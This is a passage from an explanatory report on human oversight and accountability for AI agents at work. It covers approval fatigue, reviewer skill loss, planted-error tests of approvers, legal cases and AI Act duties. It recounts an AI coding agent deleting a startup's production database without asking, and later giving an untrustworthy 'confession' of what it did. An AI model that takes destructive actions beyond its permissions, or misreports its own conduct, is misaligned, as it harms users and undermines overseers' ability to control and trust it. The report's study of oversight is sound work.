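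A token that worked only in staging, or only for web domains, would have been the surest protection, because the deletion would have failed whether or not anyone was paying attention. A confirmation step at Railway would have helped if it had required a person, but an agent that can send a delete command can often confirm it too. Separate backups would have greatly reduced the damage, though they wouldn't have stopped the agent. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane put more weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's decision. That emphasis seems right for prevention, even though an agent that stopped to ask would also have avoided the problem.

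### Approving steps, approving plans and interrupting

People usually supervise an agent's actions by approving each step, approving a plan in advance, or watching the work with the power to interrupt it.

| Form of supervision | What the person can stop | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Any single action, before it happens | One dangerous command among dozens of routine ones |
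| Approving a plan | A wrong goal or a poor approach | Steps the agent improvises later |
| Watching and interrupting | Damage that builds up slowly | Damage that takes seconds |

Approving each step gives a person the most control in theory, but users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Police in Spain followed the risk scores of VioGén, a system for domestic abuse cases, 95% of the time, and People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* points out that this rate is ambiguous in the same way.

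Planting a bad request can show whether people approve requests out of justified trust or inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It missed six that the testers refused, so adding human approval would have raised the total stopped by about half a percentage point, to 943 (89.6%).

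However, these testers had little reason to care, because they worked in a test environment where a ruined database wouldn't have affected them. Developers protecting their own projects might refuse more often. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

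Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests they at least read them. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on the data, concludes that people excel at judging plans, but the rejection rate isn't enough to establish that, because users may reject good plans after changing their minds or approve bad ones. Plans do cover the decisions people tend to make themselves. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The PocketOS deletion was a decision of the second kind, which people mostly leave to the agent.

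As users gain experience, they approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. In the study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking everything beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

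Some of the change may have more ordinary causes. Manual approval was the default, and some newcomers may not have changed it yet. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it, leaving a different mix of users at 750 sessions. An agent that doesn't pause for approval also gives its user more to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these interruptions usefully steer the agent, but they don't show that users would catch a dangerous action.

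Interrupting also requires attention for as long as the agent works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites Norman Mackworth's experiments of 1948–50, in which people watching for rare signals became much worse at spotting them within half an hour. An agent can reduce this burden by stopping to ask when it is unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

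### Why a better agent can let more errors through

A reviewer may also stop checking because it no longer seems worth her time. Let q be the agent's error rate, d the share of errors she catches when she checks, L her own loss from each error that gets through, and c the cost of checking one case. Checking saves her qdL on average, so she checks when

qdL > c

Suppose d is 0.8, L is 100 and c is 5. She checks when the error rate is above 6.25%.

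| Agent's error rate | Value of a check to her | Does she check? | Cases that pass with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | Yes | 2% |
| 7% | 5.6 | Yes | 1.4% |
| 6% | 4.8 | No | 6% |
| 5% | 4 | No | 5% |
| 2% | 1.6 | No | 2% |

Cutting the agent's error rate from 10% to 5% raises the share of cases that pass with errors from 2% to 5%. The agent's error rate would have to fall to 2% for the final work to be as good as it was with the worst agent in the table.

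The reviewer is still better off with the 5% agent. She loses 5 per case with it, compared with 7 with the 10% agent (5 from checking and 2 from missed errors). Her firm may also be better off if it pays for her time and, like her, loses 100 per error. But if each error costs the firm 200, switching to the 5% agent raises its total cost per case from 9 to 10. The firm is worse off with the 5% agent whenever an error costs it more than about 167.

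Training her to catch more errors wouldn't give her a reason to check the 5% agent, because even if she caught all of them, a check would save her only as much as it cost. The firm could instead reduce the cost of a check to below 4, perhaps by putting the invoice and the order side by side, or raise her loss per error above 125. Anthropic's testers are an extreme case of the same problem. Their loss per error, L, was close to zero, so the formula predicts that they would hardly check, however dangerous the commands were.

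### Small differences in checking ability

In this example, the reviewer can't choose whether to use the agent or how hard to check. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can choose both. She can do a task herself, give it to an AI system without checking the result, or give it to the system and check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task, though she may get it wrong too.

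Let a be the chance that the AI gets the task right, h the chance that she does, and d again the share of the AI's errors that she catches. If she delegates the task, the chance of a correct result is

a + (1 − a)dh

The last term covers cases in which the AI fails, she notices, and her own attempt succeeds. She catches more errors if she puts in more effort or is better at checking, but each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before.

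In the model, a worker's expected payoff rises or falls at a constant rate as she delegates more of her work. She therefore does best by delegating either all of her tasks or none, depending on whether delegating one makes her better or worse off. A small change in her ability can switch her from delegating everything to delegating nothing, or the reverse.

Illustrative values from Huang and colleagues show how this happens. The AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. She gains 8 from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. If doing a task herself lowers her payoff by 1, she gets 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. She would get 3.1 by delegating without checking, so she won't do that.

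The model represents a person's ability to check the AI's work with a number, α. At α = 0.35, the best she can get by delegating and checking is 3.495, which is less than she gets working alone, so she does everything herself. At α = 0.36, she can get 3.516, so she delegates everything. She then catches about 35% of the AI's errors, and the share of correct results falls from 75% to 74%. At α = 1, she would catch 61% of the errors, and 81% of results would be correct, compared with 75% when she works alone.

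A better AI can also do harm in this model. Suppose the worker's α is only 0.1, so checking isn't worth her effort. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, she does the work herself and gets 75% right. If the AI improves to 68%, delegating without checking gives her a payoff of 3.52, just above the 3.5 she gets alone. She then delegates everything, and the share of correct results falls from 75% to 68%. Her employer would have preferred the old AI because it loses more from failures than she does.

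The worker in the model isn't lazy or biased, and she knows exactly how good the AI is, so a firm couldn't solve the problem just by warning workers about automation bias. Real workers are probably less exact, and many would switch gradually. Some employers also forbid delegation without a check. The basic model treats α as fixed, although using the AI might change it.

### Losing the skill to check

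In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people to step in when something unusual happens, while taking away the routine work that would have kept them skilled enough to do so. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer".

In one account, a user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. As she does less of the work, she gets less practice at noticing problems. If the agent's developers then train it on her approvals, it may learn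 to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which gives her even less reason to look closely.

Each decision to rely on the agent may be reasonable. *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, gives the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas Smith. He argues that following advice reliably better than one's own judgement is often rational, but that doing so throughout a career may erode the abilities that meaningful control depends on. Institutions add to this if they ask only people who depart from the recommendation to give reasons. Telling people to be braver won't help, because cowardice isn't why they defer.

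A gradual loss of skill can cause a sudden jump in errors. In the checking example, the reviewer checks the agent with the 10% error rate only as long as she catches more than half of its errors. As her d falls from 0.8 towards 0.5, the share of cases that pass with errors rises from 2% to almost 5%. Once d drops below 0.5, she stops checking and the share doubles to 10%. Junior staff may never reach 0.5. In an example adapted from the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), a lawyer who has only reviewed AI-drafted contracts may not develop a feel for what a contract strategically leaves out.

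There is still little evidence that agents cause lasting skill loss. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports, research on older forms of automation, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. The connectivity finding doesn't show that those people later wrote or judged essays worse. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is somewhat encouraging, but that study covered only a few months and didn't test skills. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out.

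Their proposals try to protect both reviewers' attention in the moment and their skill over time. A developer could make the agent stop before consequential actions, group related changes for a person to review together, and let software check whatever doesn't need judgement. An employer could give reviewers regular practice without AI, rotate their tasks, enforce breaks, and drop output targets that reward quick approval. It could also assign reviews only to people who don't benefit when the work passes. Breaks and rotation have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice their own fatigue.

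They also propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the agent's work, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This measures attention and can make checking worthwhile again. Take the agent with a 5% error rate, which the reviewer had stopped checking. Suppose the firm plants errors in another 2% of cases, so that she faces errors in 7%, and she loses the same 100 for missing a planted one. A check is now worth 5.6 to her, so she resumes checking, and real errors get through in only 1% of cases. The firm has to make sure the planted errors do no harm if she approves them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

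Mitchell and colleagues, like several researchers who have studied persuasion by agents, suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial that gives reason to doubt that this helps. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Forming a view first didn't improve performance overall. In the final stage, physicians who did so were right 52% of the time, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time.

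The study was a small laboratory test of one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and AI systems at work rarely fail so completely. Still, it suggests that writing down an opinion, which can protect a reviewer's good judgement from the agent's influence, doesn't help a reviewer who isn't able to make that judgement.

### Three conditions for oversight, and the case for doing without it

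The management scholar Nicolai Foss sets out three conditions for effective oversight in a November 2026 essay, *The Illusion of "a Human in the Loop"?* (summarised in Heil, 2026, *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*). A reviewer needs the expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable. She needs independent judgement, so that she considers alternatives instead of starting from the agent's assumptions. She also needs effective authority, which includes time, access to information and freedom from pressure to approve.

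A reviewer can meet some of these conditions and still control very little. The Greenfields analysts knew the methods and were free to refuse, but they mostly went along with what the agent favored. Foss thinks this trial bears mainly on independence. A senior accountant with strong opinions of her own may lack effective authority if she has to approve 300 invoices in one morning. At PocketOS, expertise and independence made no difference to the deletion because nobody had a chance to use them.

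A British parliamentary committee took a similar view in September 2026, saying that the "mere presence" of a person isn't enough for meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that a reviewer must have the practical power to act on her judgement in the time available. An employer can test whether reviewers have enough time more easily than it can test their independence. It could measure how long a proper check takes, multiply by the number of cases, and see whether the total fits into the working day.

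Some decisions may go better without a reviewer even when she meets all three conditions, because she can also overrule the agent when it is right. Suppose the agent is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share d of its errors and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct answers. She improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)d > aw

If an agent is right 95% of the time and a reviewer corrects 80% of its errors, she lowers overall accuracy once she overturns more than about 4.2% of its correct answers. If the agent is right 99% of the time, that threshold falls to about 0.8%. As agents improve, a reviewer has to be more certain before she intervenes, and she may have had less practice at judging when to intervene. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that human involvement tends to reduce the AI's accuracy in tasks where AI exceeds human expertise.

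In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight of AI that supports decisions. He says people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the AI less in the cases where its advice would help them most. He recommends that decision makers who recognise this weakness commit in advance to following the AI. Huang and colleagues cite seemingly conflicting research in which people relied on AI more when tasks were harder, even though the AI was less accurate on them. Both could be true if people rely on the AI when they can tell that a case is hard and ignore it when they can't. Either way, their own sense of difficulty would be a poor guide to when they should intervene.

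The argument for removing the reviewer is strongest when decisions are frequent and easy to reverse, and the right answer becomes known soon afterwards. A firm can then measure a, d and w, and drop the review if it makes results worse. The argument is weaker for choices like those in the Greenfields trial, which have no right answer and where part of the reviewer's job is to decide whose interests count. It also depends on the agent staying as accurate as it has been. A clinic that had committed to following the heart-sound AI when it was 90% reliable would have kept following it when it was 0% reliable, so someone would still need to test the AI regularly and have the power to end the commitment.

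Foss accepts that AI may handle some decisions better, and Anthropic's approach to coding lets software review the routine steps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A developer who reviews one change to her own company's database has far more to lose than Anthropic's testers did, and she hasn't just clicked through 50 harmless requests, so the testers' 13.6% doesn't necessarily make her review pointless.

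## Accountability: who answers for the result

Suppose an invoice from a regular supplier arrives with new bank details. Heath Ledger's memo doesn't mention the change, the manager signs, and £40,000 goes to a fraudster. Someone who asks who was responsible could mean any of four things.

Someone asking who is responsible for the loss might want to know who caused it. The fraudster, the agent's omission and the manager's signature all did. They might instead want to know who is to blame. A manager who had plenty of time and never looked at the bank details deserves some criticism. If she had 300 invoices to approve that morning, whoever gave her that workload probably deserves more. An auditor will ask who has to explain the payment, and that may be a finance director who did nothing wrong. The real supplier, still unpaid, will ask who is liable. The firm will usually still owe the £40,000,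 whatever happened in its finance department.

Accountability covers the last two questions, since it means having to explain a result and bear its consequences. The finance director, rather than the agent, can therefore be accountable for a loss that the agent caused.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could justly be held responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would do after it had adapted to the building, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

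Applied to someone who approves an agent's work, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if she had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The approver lacked control, knowledge or both.
3. The agent can't be responsible, because it is a machine.
4. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias wrote about manufacturers and operators, and he left the third premise unstated. He mentioned approvers only in a footnote, where he dismissed the idea that a human expert could verify a machine's diagnoses and take responsibility for them. If an expert were available every time, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. He was wrong about that, since Swedish radiologists read mammograms alongside software, and the Greenfields analysts worked faster with an agent than others did without one. But his reasons for thinking that supervision fails also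 apply to approvers, who can't supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them. Heath Ledger's manager knew less than the machine when the memo left out the new bank details, and at PocketOS the machine worked too fast.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the first premise is much more plausible for blame than for other kinds of responsibility. People often have to explain or pay for things they didn't control, because of their role. An employer has to pay for many of its employees' mistakes even if it didn't foresee them. In the United States, a federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Under such rules, everyone knows in advance who will have to answer for the result, which gives that person a reason to prepare. The rules are fair only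 if the role also comes with enough power and time to do the job.

An approver may lack knowledge because she decided not to look. A reviewer who stops checking invoices once an agent's error rate falls to 5% doesn't know which ones are wrong, but she knows that about one in 20 is. She can be responsible for accepting that rate, even if she couldn't have known about a particular mistake. Matthias rejects this view because a statistic about a machine's performance doesn't guarantee against errors, but that seems too strict. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know whether a child will step out, and we still blame him for taking the risk.

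Other people may have had the control that the approver lacked. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces an agent's deletion of a live database to the people who defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. At PocketOS, people had also decided where to keep the backups and whether a deletion needed confirmation. Medsker and Virmani accept that no single person controls every link in such a chain, so each may deserve only a little blame.

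Matthias's defence of the manufacturer also depends heavily on the assumption that machines keep learning while in use. Many agents built on language models don't retrain themselves during use. Their behaviour still varies with the instructions and documents they receive, but a developer can test the same model that the customer will use.

**Machines as legal persons.** Courts can order a company to pay damages even though it isn't human. A legislature could give agents a similar status and require each to have an insurance fund. However, a company has its own assets, and its directors have reason to change how it behaves when it loses money. An agent's maker or user would have to provide the money for its fund, so they would pay anyway, perhaps only up to the size of the fund. The third premise therefore seems right for today's agents. Medsker and Virmani add that the word "autonomous" confuses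 the matter. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can adopt moral principles of its own. Blaming a failure on "autonomous behaviour" can suggest that the agent is autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

Even if all three premises hold for the approver, the firm that deployed the agent may still be responsible, because it chose the agent, profits from it and can insure against its mistakes. The argument supports only the narrower claim that there may be losses for which nobody deserves much blame, although somebody still has to explain them and pay. Such losses existed before machines could learn. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars rover from Earth and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He says nobody is responsible in that case and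 society shares the cost.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people usually blame someone. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how that blame can fall on the nearest person even when she had little control over the automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

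One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled and kept pulling when he should have pushed it down. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

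The plane's design made the pilots' task harder. They couldn't feel each other's movements through the controls, and at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose, which was the correct move, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where they got more practice monitoring than flying.

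The official investigation listed problems with training and the system's feedback as well as the crew's mistakes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks autopilot certification encourages this. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The one on Flight 447 did that, so the crew was the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

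The pilots did make the decisive error, but Elish argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. She chose well-known accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common it is, and she also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians saw a message indicating that no dose had been delivered, so they couldn't have known about the fault. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had traced the fault to the software.

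The comparison suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when they visibly had a chance to intervene. An approver always appears to have had that chance, because signing implies that she could have refused. A firm that requires a sign-off without allowing time for a proper check gains little control over the agent, though it has someone to blame if something goes wrong.

### Who decides and who answers at work

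The interviews in *From Tool to Agent* show authority and accountability coming apart in ordinary work, without any accident. Lee and colleagues found three arrangements among their 16 workers:

| Role of the AI | Workers | Who decides | What the worker answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors who used diagnostic software | The doctor | Her own decision |
| Arbiter | Five bankers who used automated underwriting | The software | The software's decision, to the customer |
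| Manager | Five workers who used scheduling, hiring or planning software | The software sets the expected course, and the worker can sometimes depart from it | Mainly departures from that course |

When the AI was an assistant, the doctors had both authority and accountability. "The human is still the gold standard," said one radiologist. He wanted the software to warn him when it was likely to be unreliable, such as when a scan differed from those used to train it. The doctors were confident that they made the final decision, but interviews can't confirm this because they can't show how often a doctor's diagnosis would have changed if the software had flagged something else.

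The bankers had to defend decisions they hadn't made. One said of customers who had been turned down, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had two apparently similar customers, one of whom had recommended him to the other. The software approved one and denied the other, and he could only apologise. Some bankers knew of circumstances the software seemed to ignore, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency, but they had little opportunity to add this information or change the result. More authority and better explanations would have helped. The bankers wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer, which a bare refusal didn't include.

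The separation between authority and accountability was less obvious when the AI acted as a manager. A recruiting director could reject the software's recommendation, but then had to explain himself to his team. He said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If he followed a poor recommendation, he probably wouldn't have to explain anything. He had formal authority to make either choice but was accountable for only one. A firm could correct this by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including some where the worker agreed with the software.

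The pressure to follow the system was more direct in formal scheduling. A crew member at a chain of outlets said that someone came in once a week to check whether staff were following it. A colleague said they followed it for a while after being told off, then went back to their own ways. He also wondered why the same person was always assigned to the bar. Explaining one day's rota wouldn't have answered that, because his complaint was about a pattern over many days.

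With so few people, all in the United States, the study can't show how common each arrangement is. Each role also came mostly from one line of work, so some of the differences may be due to medicine or banking rather than the AI's position. The interviews show that an employer can't work out who is accountable from the agent's level of autonomy alone. Two equally autonomous underwriting systems would put bankers in different positions if only one bank let its staff correct the result.

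### When a score counts as the decision

A supplier of AI can avoid accountability by saying it only gives advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about the underlying data, SCHUFA gave her her score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the details secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

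The case depended on Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only if there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the involvement of a human there might have kept it outside Article 22. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, which met the condition that the decision be based solely on automated processing. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and this condition was met because, according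 to the German court, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The CJEU wanted to close a gap in the law. If the lender alone counted as having made a decision, the applicant could have used her right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" only against the lender, which generally didn't have that information, and not against SCHUFA, which did. After the judgment, such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) lets the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

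This comes close to treating real authority as a legal test, but the judgment doesn't set a percentage or require the counterfactual test, which changes the score and keeps everything else the same. That test would show whether a lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score does so because of the score or because those applicants also have low incomes and large debts. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this woman's case.

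The same reasoning could apply to an outside company whose agent ranks job applicants, if the recruiter interviews only the people at the top of its list. The outcome is less clear if an employer runs its own agent and a recruiter reviews the results carefully, because the employer would then hold the information that applicants need. Article 22 protects only people, so a company whose invoice Heath Ledger rejects couldn't rely on it.

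### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Two of its articles divide the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 concerns the system's design. Paragraph 4, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in part, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets its overseers understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. The overseers must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

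Article 26 covers how the deployer uses the system. Paragraph 2, quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must keep logs for at least six months, tell workers when such a system is used in the workplace, and inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions.

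These duties match Foss's conditions for effective oversight fairly well. Competence corresponds to expertise, while authority and support could include enough time to check. But neither article specifies how much time is enough, and awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for independent judgement. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. A provider can warn an overseer about automation bias, but her employer decides how many cases she has to review in a morning.

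Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Sorting job applications, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, and their safety components | AI in some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

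One reason for the delay was that the technical standards firms would use to show compliance were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. The rules will also exempt most systems already in use on those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring the systems intended for them into compliance. Suppliers often replace the model behind an agent, so whether an agent stays exempt may depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

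The recruiter's shortlisting agent would fall under Annex III of the European Commission's *AI Act*, but Heath Ledger probably wouldn't be covered at all, because paying suppliers isn't among the Act's high-risk uses. Heath Ledger's manager would have to rely on her employer for the time and authority to check its work.

### Air Canada's chatbot and the liability of deployers

The duty to oversee a system doesn't determine who is liable when oversight fails. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability but has since withdrawn it. Medsker and Virmani see this as part of an accountability vacuum. Ordinary law already fills some of it, as a small Canadian case shows.

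In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the airline didn't give reduced fares after travel, as stated on another page of its website, and it refused to refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, that it had failed to take reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and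 that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer.

The tribunal didn't have to find an employee at fault or decide whether anyone could have predicted that particular answer. The case is therefore a good counterexample to the responsibility gap, at least for liability. It has limited legal weight because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot that gave false information, so it doesn't settle who is liable when an agent takes a harmful action.

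A later American ruling concerned the supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. The court accepted that the company, as distinct from its software, could be the employers' legal "agent" because they had allegedly handed over to it the traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The court didn't find that Workday had discriminated.

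Suppliers also use contracts to pass responsibility to their customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service for AI coding assistants. These terms give developers ownership of what the agent produces but require them to verify it and cover certain legal claims that arise from it. Such a contract can settle whether the supplier or the customer pays, but it can't remove the customer's obligations to people who didn't sign it, such as a passenger or an unpaid vendor.

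In the fraud example, the supplier would therefore claim its £40,000 from the firm, which might be unable to recover the money from the company that sold it Heath Ledger. The firm could still blame the manager, even if the firm alone is liable. Who people think is responsible may also differ from who can be made to answer, a gap known as the accountability wedge.

### What a session record should contain

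To decide how much blame the manager deserves, the firm needs to know what happened during the session, and it can't rely on her account alone. Few of the Greenfields analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, though they had no reason to hide its influence. After a costly mistake, the manager has a reason to say that the agent decided, and the vendor has a reason to say that she did. Each could say so without lying. The manager also can't report what she never saw, such as the bank details that the memo left out. The agent's own account is no better, as the "confession" at PocketOS showed.

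Formal documents don't settle the question either. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms that have to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart. The chart shows who has formal authority, and an approval log shows that someone clicked a button, but neither shows whether that person looked at anything first.

Aviation has a better model. Two years after Flight 447 crashed, searchers recovered its recorders from the ocean floor. One held the pilots' voices and the other held data from the plane, so investigators could compare what the crew said with what the aircraft was doing. *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (Work in Progress, 2017) explains that the data showed how the interaction between the pilots and the aircraft's technology turned a fairly minor problem into a disaster.

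A session record could do something similar for Heath Ledger:

| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's version, instructions and permissions, and who set them | Whose preferences the agent was following |
| Everything it read, and exactly what it showed the manager | Whether she could have noticed the new bank details |
| The options it presented, its recommendation and its reasons | How much of the choice was left to her |
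| Any opinion she recorded before seeing the recommendation | Whether she changed her mind |
| What she opened or edited, and when | Whether she checked the invoice or just signed |
| Every action the agent took, and which ones she had approved | Whether she had a chance to stop the payment |
| How many cases she had that day, and what happened when she refused one | Whether she had enough time and freedom to say no |

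The entries need timestamps from a common clock because their order matters. If the manager wrote "hold" before the agent recommended holding the invoice, that is evidence that the agent didn't persuade her. If she wrote it afterwards, the order doesn't show whether the agent persuaded her. The record should also keep the agent's actual outputs and commands, since a summary the agent writes later may leave out the same things as the original memo.

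Even a complete record of one session can't prove who had real authority, because it doesn't show what the manager would have done if the agent had recommended something else. The firm could rerun the agent on the same documents with different instructions, but it can't do the same with the manager, so it would have to compare many sessions, ideally including some in which chance determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. Session records make that comparison possible and show which steps are worth testing.

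Six months of logs may also be too short. A firm could discover the fraud in an annual audit after it had deleted the evidence, and the Swedish screening trial needed two years to count the cancers its radiologists had missed. Keeping detailed records for longer has a drawback, because they also let an employer monitor its staff. A firm could limit this by allowing access only when it is investigating a loss or testing the agent, and by keeping the records out of performance reviews.

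A record that covers only the session can itself create a moral crumple zone. Flight 447's recorders captured the pilots' last words, but not the earlier decisions about when to replace the sensors. Similarly, a log of the manager's clicks would show her signing the fraudulent invoice in four seconds, but not the meeting where somebody decided that she could handle 300 invoices in a morning, or the one where somebody decided that the memo didn't need to mention bank details.

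## Tool or collaborator: the arguments and the effect of the label

The AI agent Heath Ledger has a job title and a monthly performance review. Firms that treat an agent this way often call it a teammate or an employee, while critics say it is only a tool. The label could affect payments, because a manager who thinks of the agent as a colleague might check its payment packets less carefully and feel less responsible for what she signs.

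### What a tool is and what a collaborator is

A tool serves a goal that its user sets. It has no commitment of its own to that goal, and the user is accountable for the result. A tool can act without being asked, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating.

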